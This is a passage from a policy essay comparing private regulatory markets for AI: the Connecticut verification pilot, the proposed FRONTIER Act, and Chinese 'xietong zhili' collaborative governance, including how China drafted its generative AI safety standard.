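Critics of private oversight object that developers would choose and pay their own regulators. A regulator that finds few problems costs its customers less, so regulators that need customers have a reason to be lenient. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might collude with AI companies to cheat on government goals. They answer that a lenient regulator would risk losing its licence, and that its competitors would have a reason to expose it. They add that a government might find it easier to supervise five or ten regulators than a thousand companies.

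Hadfield and Clark also describe two similar failures. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies judged the safety of investments without formal government oversight and were legally protected from liability for their mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems for the 737 MAX, the aircraft involved in two fatal crashes. Before the crashes, government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the agency's oversight was inadequate. Hadfield and Clark conclude that private regulators need a well-funded public supervisor, but concede that their scheme cannot create the political will to pay for one.

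That is a fair reading of the Boeing case, but it leaves out an important part of the problem with the rating agencies. The issuers of many of the investments paid for the ratings, and a regulatory market would reproduce that arrangement. Licensing and audits would make it safer than it was in 2008, but how much safer depends on what government can measure. Traffic accidents are frequent and public, so a lenient regulator of self-driving cars would soon have visibly worse results. For rare disasters, however, a lenient regulator and a strict one could have identical records for years. The objection is therefore most serious for the catastrophic risks that recent American proposals emphasise.

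A government could still license private regulators but assign one to each company, instead of letting companies choose, and pay for the work from a levy on the industry. This would weaken the conflict of interest, but also the competition for customers that is supposed to attract investment.

Another alternative is mandatory insurance, which the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed as part of a wider reform of AI liability. An insurer loses its own money when a covered harm occurs, so it has a direct reason to charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. A private regulator suffers only if government notices its failure. But insurers also compete for customers, and they have little data for pricing disasters that have never happened. Policies have limits, so insurers have no financial reason to worry about damage beyond them. Insurance seems better suited to frequent, measurable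 injuries than to catastrophes, and it gives the public no more say than a regulatory market does.

### From the theory to legislation

Legislators have mostly taken up the idea in altered forms. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies authorised by government would certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that failed, was similar and, as introduced, gave certified developers a defence against some injury claims. In terms of Freeman's aggregate accountability, certification replaces part of the check that lawsuits provide, so the certifier's work has to be good enough to make up for harmed people losing some of their ability to sue.

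Connecticut has enacted a more cautious version. Governor Ned Lamont signed it on 27 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026). Under section 33 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the Department of Consumer Protection will run a pilot from July 2027 to June 2030 with up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers who choose to take part can use their verification as evidence in lawsuits against them over personal injury or property damage, but only for the risks it covers. They lose this advantage if they acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make corrections that the IVO required. They cannot use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency, so public enforcement remains a separate check.

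The Connecticut law departs from Hadfield and Clark's central condition for legitimacy, which is that government should decide how much risk is acceptable. Each applicant to become an IVO chooses which risks it will check, proposes an acceptable level for each, and suggests the measures and targets. The department then approves the applicant and signs an agreement that fixes the programme's scope and minimum standards. Officials can refuse a bad proposal, but the private body makes the first decision about acceptable risk. Section 33 requires verification to be transparent to the public but does not provide for public comment on the proposed risk levels. It also requires applicants to submit policies for avoiding conflicts of interest, but does not specify who pays the IVOs. These gaps matter less in a small voluntary pilot than they would in a permanent scheme. The department must evaluate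 the pilot by the end of 2028, when it will have at most eighteen months of experience to judge.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is closer to the original theory because it would make verification compulsory. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026. It was referred to committee that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. According to BillTrack50, the bill would also override state laws that place new duties on AI developers, such as auditing and incident reporting. It might leave Connecticut's voluntary pilot in place but would probably override a compulsory state scheme.

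The verification requirement would apply to a developer that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each developer would choose and hire an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce. The IVO would assess the developer's safety practices and report at least every six months. It could recommend corrections and refer violations to the attorney general, and it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce to an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend the model. Unlike Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, IVOs could not impose fines themselves.

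Probably only a handful of companies meet those thresholds, which removes much of the advantage of supervising a few regulators instead of a thousand firms. Hadfield and Clark themselves note that a competitive market of regulators is hard to sustain with only two or three companies to regulate. Losing a customer would be costly for an IVO that depended on only one or two. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, report each year on the market's competitiveness and the IVOs' independence.

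Fathom, an advocacy group that supports IVOs, praises the bill for holding both developers and verifiers to one public standard. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Congress would set the outcome, but so abstractly that the IVOs and the officials who license them would make most of the difficult judgements. The public could comment on the licensing rules through ordinary rulemaking, and developers would have to publish redacted versions of the IVOs' reports. This is interest representation with some added transparency, and affected people would have no share in decisions about any particular model.

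The bill's wording on conflicts of interest is stricter for auditors than for IVOs. Large developers would have to hire an auditor to confirm that they follow their own published safety plans, and the bill bars them from making the auditor's pay depend on its findings. Section 5, which governs IVOs, has no such ban. The bill instead requires the Department of Commerce to write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and to make IVOs report their funding, and applicants for IVO status would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, objects that the bill still lacks truly independent verification. The department could answer part of that objection by extending the ban on result-dependent pay to IVOs, but developers would still choose who assessed them.

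The bill requires an IVO to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which limits what the developer can do with an unwelcome one. An IVO could also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This exception gives an IVO a good reason to put its concerns in writing.

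The FRONTIER Act would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, which the injured person would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations might accept work that could expose them to billion-dollar claims. But Hadfield and Clark blamed the failure of the rating agencies on protection from liability and a lack of government oversight, and the bill addresses only the lack of oversight. Mandatory insurance, by contrast, relies on exposure to liability. The Department of Commerce would have to catch IVOs that were careless but not dishonest, because they would have little to fear from the courts.

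## Xietong zhili in Chinese writing on AI governance

American proposals for private oversight put a third party between AI companies and the government. Chinese writers more often start from a state that already leads, and ask how companies, researchers and the public can work together under its coordination. The usual Chinese term for this is xietong zhili (协同治理). Xietong means working together in a coordinated way, and zhili means governance. Translators often render the phrase as "collaborative governance", but Chinese scholars also link it to a theory from physics.

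### Physics and public administration

The German physicist Hermann Haken developed synergetics (协同学) in the 1970s to explain how the parts of a system become ordered without anyone directing them. His best-known example was the laser. At low power, the atoms in a laser emit light independently. Above a threshold, one light wave dominates, the atoms emit light in step with it, and their combined light sustains the wave. Haken called a quantity such as the strength of that wave an "order parameter" because it describes the whole system and also governs how each part behaves.

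Liu Hongxia and Deng Jiayi (2021), in *协同治理的理论生成逻辑及动力机制*, trace xietong zhili to the combination of synergetics with governance theory from the social sciences. They take the image of a system moving in step from synergetics, but they explain what makes collaboration work mostly with the categories of Emerson, Nabatchi and Balogh's 2012 American framework. These are leadership, incentives, interdependence and uncertainty, followed by principled engagement, shared motivation and the capacity for joint action.

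Synergetics can describe how coordination arises but not why people should accept it, because the atoms in Haken's laser have no interests and are owed no explanation. It also fits awkwardly with state leadership, since order in the laser arises without central direction.

Tian Peijie complained in a history of the concept, *协同治理概念考辨* (2014), that Chinese researchers rarely cited Western work on collaborative governance. In 2021, Cao Haijun and Liang Sai wrote in *理解“中国之治”的密钥* that scholars in China and abroad generally accept Ansell and Gash's definition. But Cao and Liang put the Communist Party at the centre of collaboration. They compare its leadership to the pole star, an image from Confucius, which stays fixed while the other stars turn around it. Ansell and Gash expect a public agency to start the collaborative forum, but they also expect participants to aim for consensus, which is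 hard to reconcile with one participant's permanent authority over the rest.

Wang Shaoguang, a political scientist at Tsinghua University, argues in *治理研究* that mainstream governance research has mostly promoted neoliberal policy with little solid evidence, and that "governance" became popular because it is vague. Wang would keep the imported term but have Chinese scholars define it for themselves. The complaint about evidence is partly fair, since Ansell and Gash found that very few of their cases measured whether policy improved.

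### Three terms and the role of the state

Two other terms overlap with xietong zhili. Hezuo zhili (合作治理), or cooperative governance, suggests independent partners, with the state as one of them. The Chinese edition of Freeman's articles uses this term in its title. Duoyuan gongzhi (多元共治), or governing by many parties, indicates several kinds of participant but not who leads them. In xietong zhili, the state usually coordinates. These distinctions are tendencies, and writers often mix the terms.

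Zhou Lingyi, a public administration scholar at Fudan University, applies xietong zhili to cooperation between local governments. Zhou's *地方政府协同治理研究* defines it as joint decision-making and implementation, with two-way exchange and shared power. Zhou finds that higher levels of government matter more in China than in the West. These higher levels order local governments to collaborate, settle conflicts of interest between them and supply resources. In some cases the local governments still work out the arrangement themselves, while in others the intervention replaces their collaboration. Zhou also identifies "symbolic" collaboration. These distinctions are useful for studying AI governance because researchers can use them to examine what the parties can still decide after the state intervenes.

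### Proposals for generative AI

One group of Chinese papers treats collaboration as a problem of incentives. A 2024 paper on disinformation, *生成式人工智能虚假信息协同共治研究*, models the government, generative AI providers and their users. The government supervises, rewards and punishes. Providers pay for technical controls and can penalise users, and users choose whether to cooperate.

The paper uses an evolutionary game, in which a strategy spreads if its payoff is higher than the alternative's. In the standard two-strategy version, the share *x* of providers that cooperate changes at the rate *x*(1 − *x*)(*C* − *D*), where *C* is the payoff from cooperating and *D* the payoff from not cooperating. Cooperation spreads whenever *C* is larger than *D*, and policy can change either payoff.

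In the simulations, cheaper technical controls made providers more willing to cooperate, and cheaper supervision did the same for the government. Government penalties worked better when they fell mainly on users, although users were more sensitive to penalties from providers. Providers responded more to potential gains in reputation than to potential losses. These results depend on assumed payoffs, so they are hypotheses about real companies and users.

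The disinformation paper uses the term xietong gongzhi (协同共治), a blend of two of the terms above, which its English title translates as "collaborative governance". Its abstract mentions neither Freeman nor Ansell and Gash, and its model has little in common with their work. In the model, the three parties never meet, users have no part in making the rules, and "collaboration" means that each party does its assigned job. Wang Yi and Li Xiaolong (2026) use a similar game, with random disturbances added, to study how several parties can protect the privacy of people who use generative AI.

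Legal and policy scholars pay more attention to the division of responsibility. Liu Jinrui's *生成式大模型沿人工智能价值链的风险共治* (2025) proposes shared governance of large-model risks (风险共治) along the AI value chain, which runs from the developer that trains a model to the businesses that deploy it. Risks created in training carry over into deployment, which adds new ones, so rules for only one stage would miss some. Liu's proposal is closer to Freeman's idea of shared responsibility. It could also limit the blame-shifting that Cheong warned about, if the duties are enforceable.

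Another 2024 paper, *生成式人工智能风险治理与模式完善研究*, argues that binding rules and supervision are not enough for generative AI. It proposes a system with many kinds of participants and with monitoring and evaluation throughout. Zhang Shuhua and Zhang Xiatian (2025), in *生成式人工智能的智慧监管*, prefer the label "smart regulation" (智慧监管) for a model meant to balance development with security and efficiency with fairness. Both designs are general, and wide participation in either would not by itself give anyone outside government a share in decisions.

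### Official calls for many parties

Government texts use similar vocabulary. The 2021 guidance on algorithms called for duoyuan gongzhi, combining government supervision (政府监管), companies meeting their responsibilities (企业履责), industry self-discipline (行业自律) and public oversight (社会监督). The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, issued jointly by seven government bodies, encourage companies, industry associations and research institutions to collaborate (协作) on innovation and risk prevention. The AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024, lists "coordinated response" (协同应对) as one of its principles. *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (2025), from CNNIC, which manages China's internet domain names, presents the Measures and the Framework as foundations for the healthy and orderly development of AI.

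All three texts assign tasks to parties outside government, but none lets them share the power to make binding rules. The Measures mainly impose duties on providers. According to Hadfield and Clark, providers must adhere to "core socialist values", take effective measures against discrimination and respect other people's privacy and intellectual property. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and join a government registry of algorithms.

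### How China wrote its generative AI safety standard

Regulators needed a more detailed test for the security assessment. China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, TC260, circulated a draft in October 2023 and published a technical document early the next year, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. On 4 March 2024 the committee invited other organisations to help turn the document into a national standard. It said it wanted to make the process more open, fair and transparent and the standard more practical, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Call for Participation in Standard Compilation for Generative AI Services*. Participants had to attend meetings and be able to complete tasks assigned by the lead organisation.

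SESEC (2024), a European project that follows Chinese standards, reported that the committee's secretariat briefed companies that spring and encouraged them to join self-assessment trials based on the draft. Public comment ran from 23 May to 22 July. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China issued the final standard, GB/T 45654—2025, on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025.

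The final text, SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), lists 41 drafting organisations. Of these, 23 are companies (including Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek), eight are universities, and ten are state-backed institutes and laboratories. One of the institutes belongs to the Ministry of Public Security, which also helped issue the 2023 Measures. The list includes no consumer groups, trade unions or civic organisations.

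Under the standard, a company may not train on a data source if more than 5% of a sample from it contains illegal or harmful information. The company must test its model with questions from a bank of at least 2,000 that covers 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of those risks. The model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer, which include questions about China's political system and history.

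These numbers reflect political choices as well as technical ones. The question bank must include at least 50 questions for each of 17 risks concerning socialist values or discrimination, but only 20 for each of the other 14, such as violations of privacy or copyright. The first group includes incitement to subvert the state, harm to the country's image, terrorism and ethnic hatred. For several of these, reasonable people could disagree about what counts.

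Set against Ansell and Gash's six criteria, the process comes out as follows.

| Criterion | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A public agency starts the forum | A national standards committee began the work and invited participants | Yes |
| Participants include non-state parties | Companies made up more than half of the drafting organisations | Yes |
| Participants help make decisions | Drafters helped write the text, commenters could only advise, and two state agencies issued it | Partly |
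| The forum is organised and meets collectively | A lead organisation assigned tasks, and drafters attended meetings | Yes |
| It aims for consensus | The committee's stated aims were openness, fairness, transparency and practicality | Unclear |
| Its subject is public policy | The standard supports the regulation of public AI services | Yes |

The process looks much like American negotiated rulemaking, except in how the organisers chose participants. American agencies looked for representatives of the affected interests, while TC260 asked for organisations that could do the work. That criterion favours companies and research institutes over the people who use AI or whose data train it.

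The consultation draft, SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), told companies to assess whether their chip supply was secure and to give data annotators, the workers who label training data, enough time for each task. It also recommended that companies publish a summary of the training data that involves intellectual property. The final version drops all three provisions and adds rules for models that run on users' own devices.

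The final standard does not explain these changes, so they could have come from public comments, the trials or the officials in charge. But two of the deleted provisions would have helped annotators and copyright holders, who had no organisations of their own among the drafters. The standard still requires companies to get separate consent to train on sensitive personal information and to let users stop them from training on what they type. If the opt-out is a menu option, it can be no more than four clicks from the main screen.

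### Coordination and the power to refuse

On a favourable view of this process, the state coordinated parties who could not have coordinated themselves. The drafting companies compete with one another, so if only one of them paid for careful filtering and testing, it would bear costs that its rivals avoided. A common standard puts the same demands on all of them. The state also took only about eight months to go from the Interim Measures to a detailed technical document, and Hadfield and Clark cite China's speed in writing technical rules for AI as a possible advantage of its ability to intervene directly in companies.

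Ansell and Gash's model gives this view some support, because Chinese companies have few other places to contest such a standard and so have more reason to compromise. But Ansell and Gash were writing about parties who depend on each other. A Chinese AI company needs the state's permission to offer many of its services to the public, and it has no comparable leverage over the state.

On the critical view, companies can therefore influence the standard's wording but cannot refuse to follow it. The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies may in principle ignore. But SESEC reports that, in practice, providers must assess themselves against these requirements when they register their algorithms, and must send the results to the regulator. Companies are accountable mostly to the state, through its regulators. Users can complain to a company, which must handle complaints within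 a time limit that it sets itself, but the standard gives neither users nor companies a way to hold regulators accountable for the rules.

Hadfield and Clark add that Chinese law requires private companies to maintain an internal Communist Party organisation. They say this gives the party-state a direct view of the company's operations and technology, and perhaps growing influence over them. Similar access would have helped members of New York's task force, but in China the information goes to the party-state rather than to representatives of the public. Party organisations also complicate Ansell and Gash's second criterion, because a company that contains one is not entirely outside the state.

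Chinese AI companies have some power. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024; published in a law journal in 2025), the legal scholar Angela Zhang argues that China's AI laws do much to help the industry by conveying information and helping people coordinate. In her view, recent laws, including the Interim Measures, offer the Chinese public little protection. On this account, companies have no formal right to refuse the government's demands but have influence because it wants them to succeed, while the public has neither that influence nor that support.

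Zhang also identifies a risk to the state itself. The University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang* says that the government is mobilising the "whole of society" to develop AI, and that its top policymakers may not see the full harm until it is too late to reverse. Independent critics and courts can alert a government to harm sooner. In *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom* (2025), Zhang counts judicial review and local experimentation among the strengths of American regulation, and describes the Chinese system as more centralised, more volatile and friendlier to business.

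The safety standard fits this criticism only in part. Regulators finished it after Zhang made the original argument, and its rules on consent, children and complaints would protect the public if companies followed them. But CSET, in the introduction to its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), doubts whether regulators can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models so quickly.

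### China in a regulatory market

Hadfield and Clark's objection to private standards bodies applies less to China, where the government makes the political choices itself through binding law. They accept, though, that few people would call the result democratic. China also relies on a standards committee for technical detail, but state agencies issue what it produces.

Hadfield and Clark think China could nevertheless take part in a global regulatory market, since it and the United States could each license regulators without agreeing on technical standards. Some common requirements might still emerge as a condition of access to global markets. When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, for example, it had to strengthen intellectual property protection and change how it managed state-owned enterprises. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that people still debate whether those changes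 lasted.

This could work for a narrow technical question, such as whether a facial-recognition system is equally accurate for different ethnic groups. It would be harder for chatbots, because a regulator licensed in both countries would have to enforce China's limits on political speech only for users in China. Governments would also have to trust the regulator. Hadfield and Clark describe Party organisations inside Chinese private companies. If a Chinese private regulator had one, American officials might doubt its reports even if its tests were sound.
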